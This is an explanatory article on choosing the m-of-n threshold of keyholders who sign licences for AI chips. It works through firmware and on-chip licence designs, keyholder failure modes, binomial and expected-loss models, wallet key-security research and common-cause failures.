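# How Many Keyholders Should Approve an AI Chip Licence: Choosing m and n

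## What an AI chip licence is and why the threshold matters

An AI chip licence is a digitally signed, time-limited message that a chip needs to keep working. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. These chips are the accelerators that fill data centres and do most of the arithmetic behind large AI models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make them, so people who work on AI governance have long thought governments could enforce rules through the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any "stop" signal. Licences expire so that the chip stops by itself if new permission doesn't arrive.

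Whoever signs the licences has some control over a great deal of computing power. To keep any single party from having that control alone, several proposals divide the signing among n separate *keyholders*, people or institutions that each hold one key. Under these proposals, a licence takes effect once any m keyholders have signed it. This is an *m-of-n rule*. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, any two of the three keyholders can approve a licence.

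The right values of m and n depend on how often keyholders turn corrupt, give in to threats, lose control of their keys or go missing, and on how often several of them do so together. No body that licenses AI chips has published an operating record, so the evidence must come from probability models, experiments and institutions that guard other kinds of keys.

Chips that enforce a licence are still mostly proposals. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggested that firmware updates could put an early "operating licence" on exported chips, tied to the terms of the export licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats licensing as a future option, for use if the risks of AI come to warrant it or with less trusted buyers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates on-chip metering, which most of these schemes rely on,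 as still in need of research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

### How a chip checks a licence

The most concrete design, from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, and needs no new hardware on chips that already have common security features. Each licence is a small file that holds a device number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

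When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the device number matches its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense and that the signature is the regulator's. If all the checks pass, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and repeats the process with the next licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing until someone supplies one.

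That stop is abrupt because there is no *grace period* in which a chip keeps running after its licence lapses. Stored licences can serve the same purpose, though. Petrie would let a chip hold several to avoid needless interruptions, but also warns that owners could stockpile them to keep running through a halt in approvals. If an owner holds four weekly licences, an emergency stop may not take effect for up to a month, but the chip can also keep running if a keyholder is in hospital for two weeks.

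*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence check into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread throughout the chip, and each controls a minor but necessary piece of its logic. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, which returns a licence valid only for that number, so a licence can't be reused. The usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To bypass the check, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the chip.

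This design requires many signatures. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks, and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. No committee could read that many, so machines would have to sign them under a policy that people set. The security of the keyholders' software would then matter about as much as the keyholders' honesty.

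The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious of the three. It encloses the AI chip in a tamper-proof case together with a second processor, which can enforce rules and accept updates to them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this processor could, among other things, require an operating licence, and that a chip whose licence lapses could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that still permits small clusters, or workloads that the authorities have already approved as safe. This fallback would make a missing licence much less disruptive whatever m and n are, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be technically very hard to build and that bugs in it would be hard to fix later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that chips with three-month licences could run for three months without following a new rule,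 but that very frequent renewals would burden the operators.

A keyholder signs with a private key, and the chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. To apply an m-of-n rule, the chip can store n public keys and count valid signatures from different keyholders until it reaches m, as the pseudocode in Petrie and Aarne does for updates. Alternatively, the keyholders can each hold a share of one private key and produce a joint signature, which the chip checks like a signature from a single party. Both methods require choosing m and n.

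### Who can misuse the chips and who can shut them off

A *quorum* is any set of at least m keyholders who sign together. Suppose a 2-of-3 rule has keyholders A, B and C. If A and B sign a licence that the agreed rules forbid, C can do nothing about it. This is a *wrongful licence*, whether A and B colluded, were coerced or deceived, or had lost control of their keys.

Now suppose that A and B refuse to sign a legitimate licence. C's signature is not enough, so the result is a *stoppage*, which means that the licence is not issued because fewer than m keyholders can or will sign it. If only C refuses, A and B can still issue the licence.

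If n − m keyholders drop out, the remaining m can still sign. If one more drops out, the rest cannot, so the smallest *blocking group* has n − m + 1 members. This formula is easy to get wrong by one. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) put the votes a state needs for a veto at n − k, where their k is the m used here. Under a 2-of-3 rule, that would give every single state a veto, when blocking actually takes two.

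Add the two numbers together and the trade-off is plain:

m + (n − m + 1) = n + 1

With n fixed, each extra required signature means that it takes one more keyholder to issue a wrongful licence and one fewer to cause a stoppage.

| Rule | Smallest group that can issue a wrongful licence (m) | Smallest group that can cause a stoppage (n − m + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
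| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |

A high m protects against misuse, but if every keyholder must sign, each can demand something in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the mechanism on its own chips, then refuses to sign so that everyone else's chips stop working. Adding keyholders while keeping m at a bare majority, as in 5-of-9, raises both the number of keyholders needed for misuse and the number needed to block a licence. It also means more people to recruit, guard and keep within reach, and the extra keyholders help less than the table suggests if one government or one software flaw can compromise several of them at once.

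If a licence names a device, as in Petrie's firmware design, A and B can license their own chips and refuse licences for C's. A 2-of-3 rule allows this because any two keyholders can approve a licence or block one. Aarne and Petrie warn that in a system with three major blocs, two could collude and make demands of the third.

### What the proposals say about keyholders

The best-known threshold, three of three, comes from the essay *d/acc* (January 2025) by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin proposed a hardware "pause button" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same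 for all devices, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising every other. Buterin likes this because it makes military exemptions hard to arrange.

The essay doesn't explain why there should be three bodies, or why all three must sign. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any one body can block the licence. For an emergency brake that may be the whole attraction, since a body that sees a danger can stop the chips without persuading the others. But the chips also stop if a body is hacked, bribed or unable to function, and each added mandatory signer raises the odds of that happening in a given week. Because the signature covers all the chips or none, a state that presses a signatory to withhold also stops its own data centres, which removes one motive for abuse. This gives no such protection against someone who owns few of the chips.

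Petrie's firmware paper doesn't specify who the regulators should be, but it says chip makers probably shouldn't decide on licences because they have a conflict of interest. To guard against a leaked key, it suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two thirds. The paper gives two thirds as an illustration and doesn't derive it. A fraction alone also doesn't determine how many keyholders it takes to issue a wrongful licence or stop licensing. The rules 2-of-3, 4-of-6 and 6-of-9 all require two thirds, but a wrongful licence takes two, four and six keyholders respectively, and a stoppage takes two, three and four.

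The off-switch paper leaves who authorises chips out of scope, though Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates. The paper mentions a quorum as a countermeasure to key theft but doesn't specify m or n. The destruction of every signing key would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. That seems right, but each backup is also another copy that could be stolen.

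The flexHEG papers discuss thresholds more than any other work in this literature. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), mentions firmware that several parties renew with periodic joint signatures, but it does not name the parties or give any numbers. A year later, Petrie and colleagues wrote that a licence might need a signature from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them or all of them. They do not choose among these options, which match the two ends and the middle of the table above.

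Aarne and Petrie come closest to an argument, although mostly about updates to the chips' rules. In their basic configuration, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, and a majority can extend the current one if the approvers can't agree on a new one. Unanimity stops one faction from writing rules against another, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver block stricter rules. The majority extension stops a single approver from forcing the rules to lapse by refusing to sign. They also consider letting one signature suffice for an extension, but note that a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

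For operating licences, the same paper suggests the reverse arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so that disabling anybody's chips takes a consensus. It variously proposes requiring approval from all keyholders, a majority or just one, depending on which abuse it is trying to prevent. Each proposal is a reasonable defence against one failure, but the paper doesn't compare how likely that failure is with how likely the failure it makes easier is. A 1-of-n rule, for example, protects chip owners very well from a hostile shut-off but lets a single corrupted government license whatever it likes.

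Aarne and Petrie also doubt that the number would come from analysis. They expect that if states voted under a supermajority rule, each major state would bargain for enough votes to block the others, so decisions would again need every major state's agreement.

An update to the system that enforces a licence rule can also change the rule. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update require different numbers of signatures, with a supermajority for whole-system changes and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within fixed limits. They note that an update could change who may sign later updates and how many must sign. If such updates also cover the licence check, whoever can pass one can rewrite m and n for licences. In the firmware design, the chip maker's own signing key can make altered firmware look genuine, so one company's key could be enough to replace the code that counts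 signatures, even with nine licence keyholders.

Work from 2026 has not settled who should sign AI chip licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026) calls the licence signing key "the locus of governance authority" and lists three possible holders: a group of representatives, of whom a threshold number must sign, a regulator, or an escrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only the technical mechanisms of an AI agreement, not its institutions.

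### Four ways a keyholder can fail

Keyholders who are corrupted, coerced or hacked can cause a licence to be wrongly issued or wrongly blocked, while absent keyholders can only cause one to be wrongly blocked.

| Failure | What happens | Towards a wrongful licence | Towards a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The keyholder breaks the rules willingly, for money, loyalty or advantage | Signs a forbidden licence | Withholds a legitimate one |
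| Coercion | Someone compels the keyholder by threat, force or legal order | Signs under pressure | Refuses under pressure |
| Hacking | An attacker takes over the key or the system around it, or tricks the keyholder into signing something else | The attacker obtains a signature | The attacker destroys the key or locks the keyholder out |
| Absence | The keyholder is dead, ill, unreachable or has lost the key | None | No signature arrives |

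A keyholder who refuses to sign a forbidden licence is doing the job, so "stoppage" here refers only to the blocking of legitimate licences. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a refusal is justified. If one of Buterin's three bodies stopped signing, the rest of the world might not know for some time whether it had seen a real danger or taken a bribe.

Hacking is awkward to count because one break-in can bring an attacker one signature closer to a quorum and later leave one fewer keyholder to approve licences. A thief who copies a key leaves the original working, so approvals continue and the theft may go unnoticed. Once the theft is discovered, the sensible response is to retire the key, which leaves that keyholder in effect absent.

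A lost key affects the scheme for longer than a missed meeting does. If one key in a 3-of-5 scheme is permanently lost, the scheme becomes 3-of-4. A wrongful licence still takes three keyholders, but two can now cause a stoppage, where it used to take three. Whether the body can replace the lost key depends on the chip. The firmware design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so an update can replace it. The embedded off-switch has the public keys built into the circuit, so a replacement key would not work on chips already made unless the designers had included spares.

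The length of a licence also affects the choice of m and n. A wrongful one-week licence lets the culprits do damage for a week before they need another, while a three-month licence gives them three months. An absence leads to a stoppage only if it outlasts the licences already issued plus any grace period. The relevant probability is therefore that a keyholder stays out of reach for the whole renewal window, which is usually much less likely than being away on a given day.

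## Models in which keyholders fail independently

### The two binomial tails

The simplest model covers one renewal window. Each keyholder has the same probability p of *compromise*, meaning that someone who wants a forbidden licence gains the use of that keyholder's signature through corruption, coercion or hacking. Each also has the same probability q of being out of reach for the whole window. Keyholders fail independently in this model, so one failure gives no information about the others. Real keyholders who share a government or a software supplier don't fail independently, so the model usually makes a rule look safer than it is.

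Take a 3-of-5 rule. The chance that an attacker controls A, B and C but not D and E is p³(1 − p)². There are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five, so the chance of exactly three compromises is 10p³(1 − p)². Four or five compromises also make a quorum, so their chances go on top. For any m and n, the chance of a wrongful licence is

W(m) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

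where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of n. A stoppage takes a blocking group, so the sum for absences starts at n − m + 1:

S(m) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − m + 1 to n

Each sum is the tail of a binomial distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5% and q is 10%. Under 3-of-5, the chances of exactly three, four and five compromises are 0.113%, 0.003% and 0.00003%, which add up to about 0.12%. The corresponding chances for absences are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, or about 0.86% in total.

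| Rule | Chance of a wrongful licence | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.046% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes a wrongful licence almost 40 times less likely and a stoppage almost ten times more likely. If licences are renewed weekly, the 8.1% chance of a stoppage under 4-of-5 would mean about four missed renewals a year. A 5-of-9 rule protects against wrongful licences about as well as 4-of-5 and has roughly one-ninetieth as many stoppages, provided that the four extra keyholders are as good as the first five and as independent of one another.

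The stoppage column counts only absences, but compromised keyholders can also refuse to sign. Attackers would have them do this only if they wanted to stop chips from running. If every compromised keyholder refused to sign legitimate licences, the chance that a given signature is missing would rise from 10% to 14.5%, and the chance of a stoppage would rise to 2.4% under 3-of-5 and 16% under 4-of-5.

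These formulas magnify errors in p and q. When p is small, W(m) is roughly proportional to p raised to the power m, so halving p cuts the 3-of-5 figure nearly eightfold. If a body doesn't know whether its keyholders' compromise rate is 2% or 10%, its estimate of the chance of a wrongful licence under a 3-of-5 rule is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

### Choosing m by expected loss

Neither column can settle m alone, because one improves as the other gets worse. The usual way to combine them is to put a cost on each failure and choose the m with the lowest expected loss:

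expected loss = (cost of a wrongful licence × W) + (cost of a stoppage × S)

Suppose a stoppage causes a loss of 1 unit. If a wrongful licence causes a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.23 under 2-of-5, 0.020 under 3-of-5 and 0.082 under 4-of-5, so m should be 3. If a wrongful licence causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.124 under 3-of-5 and 0.084 under 4-of-5, so m should be 4.

There is a shortcut for finding where the answer changes. An extra signature, taking the rule from m to m + 1, prevents a wrongful licence only when exactly m keyholders are compromised. It causes a stoppage only when exactly m keyholders are present. The number of ways to choose m keyholders appears in both probabilities and cancels, which leaves a simple condition. The extra signature is worth having if

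cost ratio > tᵐ × rⁿ⁻ᵐ, where t = (1 − q)/p and r = q/(1 − p)

The cost ratio is the cost of a wrongful licence divided by the cost of a stoppage. At the illustrative rates, t is 18 and r is about 0.105.

| Cost of a wrongful licence, counted in stoppages | Best m when n = 5 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.002 to 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.38 to 65 | 3 |
| 65 to 11,050 | 4 |
| Above 11,050 | 5 |

Each further signature needs a cost ratio 171 times higher, because t/r is 171. People who disagree about the costs by a factor of ten may therefore still agree on the rule. They have more reason to argue about p, the chance of compromise. If p is 1% rather than 5%, 3-of-5 is the best rule for cost ratios from about 8 to 7,400, and a fourth signature is no longer worth requiring at a ratio of 65.

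Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the same problem for electrical relays, which can fail to close when they should or fail to open when they should, and noted that it also describes a committee voting on good and bad projects. In the notation used here, the best m is

(ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r), rounded up to a whole number

where β is the cost ratio multiplied by how often someone seeks a forbidden licence for every time someone seeks a legitimate one. With β = 100 and n = 5 the expression comes to 3.08, so m is 4.

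The frequency term can lower m. Suppose a wrongful licence does a thousand times as much harm as a stoppage, but somebody tries for one in only 1% of rounds. Then β is about 10 and m should be 3, whereas that ratio alone would give 4. This adjustment is right only if p is the chance that a keyholder would give way when somebody tries. If p comes from a record of how often keyholders have been suborned or hacked, it already reflects how rare attempts are, and applying the frequency term would count that rarity twice.

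Sah also shows that the best fraction m/n changes with n. When β is above 1, the fraction falls as keyholders are added. At the illustrative rates with β = 1,000, the best rules are 4-of-5, 6-of-9, 8-of-15 and 11-of-21. The fraction falls from 80% to 52% across these rules and approaches 44% as n grows further. Under these assumptions, Petrie's illustrative two-thirds is best for nine keyholders but not for five or fifteen. A simple majority is best for any odd n if β is 1 and the two failure rates are equal.

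These results do not determine n. *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems* considers the same two kinds of failure with unequal costs, and its 1991 abstract reports that no pair of threshold and system size maximises the expected profit. This is because adding independent keyholders can keep lowering both risks if m is chosen well, as the 5-of-9 row of the first table shows. A limit on n has to come from factors outside the model: the cost of each keyholder, the shortage of good candidates or the causes that make several keyholders fail together.

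### Keys that are safe, lost, leaked or stolen

The calculation so far treats compromise and absence as separate events, although one theft can cause both. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) accounts for this. It models a cryptocurrency wallet whose owner has several keys and decides in advance which combinations of them can spend the money. Each key is in one of four states.

| State | Can the owner use it? | Can the attacker use it? |
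|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | No | Yes |

With n keys there are 4ⁿ possible scenarios. Since the keys fail independently, the probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of each key's state. The wallet succeeds when the owner has enough keys to spend and the attacker doesn't, so

P(success) = Σ P(scenario) × [owner can spend] × [attacker cannot spend]

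where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Eyal counts it as a failure if both can spend. On a blockchain the two would bid against each other in transaction fees, and a thief can afford to offer almost the whole contents of the wallet.

For up to five keys, Eyal could test every possible rule, including those that favour some keys over others. Three keys allow 18 rules, of which 2-of-3 is best when loss and leakage are about equally likely. The wallet should accept any one key if loss is much more likely, and require all three if leakage is much more likely.

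The best threshold depends on the kind of fault as well as its frequency. Eyal gave each of three keys a total fault probability of 10% and found the best rule for different mixtures of faults. If keys can only be lost, letting any one key spend reduces the failure rate to 0.1%. If they can only leak, requiring all three gives the same rate. An even split between loss and leakage gives 1.45% under 2-of-3, and if every fault is a theft, the best achievable rate is 2.8%. No threshold handles theft well because the attacker gains a key that the owner loses.

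This also explains why a second key can be useless. With one key, the chance of success is simply P(safe). If the wallet needs both of two keys, it succeeds when both are safe, or when one is safe and the other has leaked:

P(safe)² + 2 × P(safe) × P(leak)

Dividing by P(safe) shows that requiring both keys beats using a single key only if P(safe) + 2P(leak) is more than 1. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, this means P(leak) − P(loss) > P(theft). If either key is enough, the condition is the same with loss and leakage swapped. So the owner is better off with one key when the probabilities of loss and leakage differ by less than the probability of theft. With 2% loss, 2% leakage and 1% theft, one key succeeds 95% of the time, and two keys succeed 94.05% of the time whether the owner requires both or either.

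### Why a fourth key may add nothing

Theft also produces an odd-even effect. Suppose theft is the only danger and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen. A 2-of-3 wallet survives one theft and a 3-of-5 wallet survives two, but a four-key wallet still survives only one. Under 2-of-4, a thief with two keys can spend, and under 3-of-4, two thefts leave the owner one key short. Because the fourth key adds another target for theft, the failure rate rises from 0.030% with three keys to 0.059% with four. It falls to 0.001% with five. In Eyal's theft-only results, the best rule for an even number of keys does no better than leaving one of them out.

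When keys can also be lost or leaked, the best four-key rule found in the search often gives one key more weight than the others. Key 4 plus any other key is enough to spend, and so are keys 1, 2 and 3 together. This is the same as a 3-of-5 rule in which one person holds two of the five keys.

However, if all four keys have the same fault rates, this rule fails exactly as often as 2-of-3. Under either rule, someone who has each key with probability x can spend with probability 3x² − 2x³, and the probability that the owner fails and the attacker succeeds at the same time is also equal. With 0.5% loss, 0.5% leakage and 1% theft, both rules fail 0.104% of the time, against 0.133% for 2-of-4 or 3-of-4. The lopsided rule therefore prevents the fourth key from doing harm, but the key brings no benefit. The rule becomes worthwhile when key 4 is more dependable than the others. If key 4 never failed,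 the wallet could fail only if all three of the others did.

If one institution controls two of the keys in a 3-of-5 body, then at the illustrative rates the body has the same chances of failure as a 2-of-3 body. Its chance of a wrongful licence rises from 0.12% to 0.73%, and its chance of a stoppage rises from 0.86% to 2.8%.

More keys can still make up for worse ones. With the chance of theft at 1%, Eyal compares seven keys that each have a 3% chance of loss with three keys that each have a 1% chance. The seven fail less than a tenth as often. The same holds when loss and theft are swapped. A body might reasonably prefer seven ordinary institutions to three excellent ones, if the seven are truly separate.

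### Searching for rules better than a simple count

A plain m-of-n count isn't always the best rule, but *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* gives conditions on the probabilities under which it is. When keyholders differ, a search may find a better rule, but the number of possible rules grows so fast with the number of keys that testing them all is infeasible for more than a handful.

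In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) search through scenarios instead. Their algorithm lists the scenarios from most to least likely and builds a rule that succeeds in as many of the likely ones as it can. It abandons a line of search when the remaining scenarios could not improve on the best rule so far by more than a chosen margin. They handled up to 12 keys with margins of 0.001% to 0.0001%.

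The method works because few scenarios are at all likely. In one nine-key example, there are 242,461 scenarios with at least one safe key, but only 766 have any chance of occurring. In a seven-key example where every kind of fault is possible, the 50 likeliest scenarios account for over 91% of the probability. The search becomes much slower when several kinds of fault are common.

Mouallem and Eyal consider adding weak keys to a wallet, such as a memorised password that nobody can guess but that the owner has a 30% chance of forgetting. When each regular key has a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking, the best rule they found lets the owner spend with any one weak key or with just over half of the regular keys. They report that adding two weak keys to a 2-of-2 wallet reduces its failure rate from 2% to 0.6%. By their own probabilities, however, one weak key is enough to reach 0.6%,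 and two reduce the rate to 0.19%.

Copying this rule in a licensing body would be a mistake. The rule makes any one weak key sufficient on its own, which is harmless only if no attacker can ever get hold of one. If each weak key also had a 1% chance of leaking, a wallet with two of them would fail about 2.2% of the time under the same rule, which is worse than having no weak keys. The rule would also let some keyholders issue licences alone, which an m-of-n rule is meant to prevent.

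Weak keys of the opposite kind, which are easy to leak but never lost, look more useful. The best rule found requires all of them plus at least half of the regular keys, and two such keys cut the failure rate by about a factor of ten. A licensing body could likewise require some routine confirmation in addition to the quorum, but it would need to be sure that the confirmation would always be available, because otherwise whoever supplied it could block any licence.

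Mouallem and Eyal also prove that back-and-forth questioning and random choices cannot improve on a fixed rule about which keys someone presents. The proof assumes that messages can take any length of time to arrive. A licensing body that waits a set number of days for objections does not meet that assumption, so it may have better procedures available than any m-of-n count.

### An optimal ratio of m to n

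Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the best fraction τ = m/n directly. Let U be the probability that the owner has enough keys and A the probability that the attacker does. Both should fall as τ rises, and they assume particular curves:

U = 1 − (a/2)τ² and A = 1 − (b/2)τ²

A larger a means that a high threshold locks the owner out more often. A larger b means that it stops the attacker more often. The owner loses the whole value V when locked out. If both can spend, a coin toss decides who gets the money, so the owner loses half of V on average. The expected loss is

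V(1 − U) + (V/2)UA

Substituting the two curves and collecting terms gives

V × [1/2 − (b − a)τ²/4 + abτ⁴/8]

Setting the derivative with respect to τ² to zero gives τ² = (b − a)/(ab), and so

τ* = √((b − a)/(ab))

The appendix has an extra 2 under the root that the algebra doesn't produce. The formula works only if b is larger than a, meaning that raising the threshold hinders the attacker more than the owner.

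The paper's own example has a = 1 and b = 2.5, which makes the best fraction 0.775. At that threshold, the owner can spend the money only 70% of the time and the attacker can spend it 25% of the time. The expected loss is 39% of the money, compared with 50% if there were no threshold. At fractions above 0.894, the attacker's probability of being able to spend the money becomes negative, and it reaches −25% when every key is required. Keeping b at 2 or below avoids this, but with b = 2 the formula gives n-of-n unless requiring every key would lock the owner out more than a third of the time.

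A more basic problem is the decision to treat all rules with the same fraction as equivalent. Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge that such rules may differ in practice and leave the matter to future research. At the illustrative rates the difference is very large:

| Rule | m/n | Chance of a wrongful licence | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2/3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-6 | 2/3 | 0.009% | 1.6% |
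| 6-of-9 | 2/3 | 0.0001% | 0.83% |

Doubling the number of keyholders from three to six makes a wrongful licence more than 80 times less likely and also reduces stoppages. A theory based only on the fraction of keyholders who must approve cannot predict these improvements.

The paper's main conclusion, that better security calls for a higher threshold, doesn't hold in the binomial model either. Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge that this conclusion may seem counterintuitive. It follows from their choice of curve, in which better security makes the attacker's chances drop more steeply as the threshold rises, so each increase achieves more. In the binomial model, better security means a smaller p, so the lower threshold already stops nearly every attack and an extra signature adds less protection. Sah proves that whenever β is at least 1, a higher chance of compromise raises the best m. With n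 = 5 and a cost ratio of 100, cutting p from 5% to 1% lowers the best m from 4 to 3. The binomial result is the better guide here because it comes from counting keyholders and not from an assumed curve.

A more promising idea in the paper is a threshold that changes over time. In one example, a company wallet starts as 2-of-3, becomes 1-of-3 after a year and passes to the chairman alone after five years, in case all three executives lose their keys. The optimal threshold falls over time if the owner's and the attacker's access both decay, but it can rise if the attacker's access grows quickly. A chip could follow a similar schedule and accept fewer signatures after a long gap without a licence. That would limit the length of a stoppage, but it would also give an attacker with too few keys a reason to cause a stoppage and wait for the threshold to fall.

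### Secrecy and availability have different thresholds

In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. They ask how many failures each security property, such as secrecy or availability, can survive. In an m-of-n signature scheme, the signing key stays secret through m − 1 compromises, but signing stays available through at most n − m failures.

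The "at most" allows for keyholders who do worse than stay silent. When keyholders combine their shares into one joint signature, a single corrupt share can spoil it, even if m honest keyholders are ready to sign. The chip would reject the spoiled signature, so the harm is a stoppage rather than a wrongful licence. Brandão and colleagues describe robust schemes that avoid this problem by checking each share. A chip that counts separate signatures can ignore a bad one.

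Their report also derives a two-thirds requirement, but for a different task. If computers must agree on a value while f of them may behave arbitrarily, some standard settings require at least 3f + 1 computers, so more than two thirds must be sound. If computers can only crash, a simple majority is enough under suitable assumptions about timing. With a trusted system of digital signatures set up beforehand, even one sound computer can suffice. These results could matter for the software that orders licence requests before anyone signs them, but they don't make two thirds the right threshold for the signatures.

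### What changes when the keys protect licences

In a wallet, one owner is entitled to every key and everyone else is a potential thief, but a licensing body has no such owner. Any of its keyholders may be the attacker, and others depend on its decisions without holding a key. A leaked key and a corrupt keyholder fall into the same category in Eyal's table, because in both cases the legitimate process and the attacker can each obtain the signature, but better storage helps only against leaks.

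A licensing body can also suffer one of the two failures without the other. The owner of a wallet loses the same amount whether the keys are lost or a thief takes the money, and Eyal gives the two equal weight. After a leak, however, a licensing body can still issue legitimate licences while somebody else issues forbidden ones, because the two aren't competing for a single sum of money. Leaks therefore add to the chance of a wrongful licence, losses add to the chance of a stoppage, and thefts add to both.

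The finding that a second key is useless no longer holds when wrongful licences and stoppages are weighted separately. With the same 2% loss, 2% leakage and 1% theft, a single key gives a 3% chance of a wrongful licence and a 3% chance of a stoppage. Requiring two keys reduces the chance of a wrongful licence to 0.09% and raises the chance of a stoppage to 5.91%. Both changes are 2.91 percentage points, so the second key is worth having whenever a wrongful licence does more harm than a stoppage.

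Failures also differ in how long their effects last. Bitcoin is gone for good if it is stolen or its keys are lost. A stoppage in licensing ends when enough keyholders return, so the harm depends on how long it lasts. A wrongful licence also expires, but nobody can undo the computing it allowed, and a model trained in that time still exists. Brandão and colleagues distinguish reliability, the probability of never failing, from availability, the share of time that a service works. Reliability is the better measure for a wrongful licence that could do irreversible damage, and availability suits most stoppages. The percentages in this section's tables cover one renewal window, so a body that renews licences for years has to calculate the risk over many rounds.

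A licensing body can also repair its signing system, which the wallet models leave out. Brandão and colleagues describe *resharing*, in which keyholders replace all their shares of a joint private key while the public key stays the same. Some schemes can change the threshold and the number of keyholders at the same time. A chip with the joint public key built into its circuitry could then keep working after a change from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9, without spare keys or an update. The old shares must be destroyed, because any three of the original five keyholders could otherwise still sign.

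## Models in which keyholders fail together

Under the independent model, a 5-of-9 rule appears about 35 times safer against wrongful licences than 3-of-5, but a weakness shared by all nine keyholders could eliminate the difference. Brandão and colleagues point out that if every keyholder's machine has the same operating system bug, breaking the whole scheme may be as easy as breaking one machine. The machines can differ in operating system, vendor, location and processor design, and a scheme may need variety in several of these.

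A *common cause* is one event that makes several keyholders fail together. *Correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly keyholders' failures are linked, from 0 (they fail independently) to 1 (they all fail or none do). The models below keep each keyholder's illustrative 5% chance of compromise per renewal window and change only how compromises cluster.

### One shock that hits everyone

The simplest model adds a single event that compromises every keyholder. Reliability engineers describe it with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures caused by events that make the whole group fail. This model is still the default for common causes in engineering standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026).

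Suppose the beta factor is 10%. A tenth of each keyholder's 5% risk then comes from the common shock, which has a chance c of 0.5%. The rest comes from separate failures, each with a chance of about 4.5%. A wrongful licence under 3-of-5 can arise in two ways. Either the shock arrives, or it doesn't and at least three keyholders fail separately:

W = c + (1 − c) × (chance of m or more separate failures)

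The separate failures contribute about 0.09%, so W is 0.59%, five times the independent figure.

| Beta factor | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.003% | 0.00003% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.053% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

No choice of m can push the risk below c, because an event that compromises every key supplies a quorum under any rule, including unanimity. Adding keyholders doesn't help either if the same event compromises their keys too. With a beta factor of 10%, the risk under a 5-of-9 rule is also 0.50%. The risk of a stoppage has a minimum as well, because an outage that makes every keyholder unavailable stops licences even under 1-of-n.

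The common shock also weakens the case for a high threshold. With independent keyholders, a fourth signature out of five was worth requiring if a wrongful licence did more than 65 times as much harm as a stoppage. With a beta factor of 10%, the ratio has to exceed 87. The overall danger is greater, but another signature can prevent less of it.

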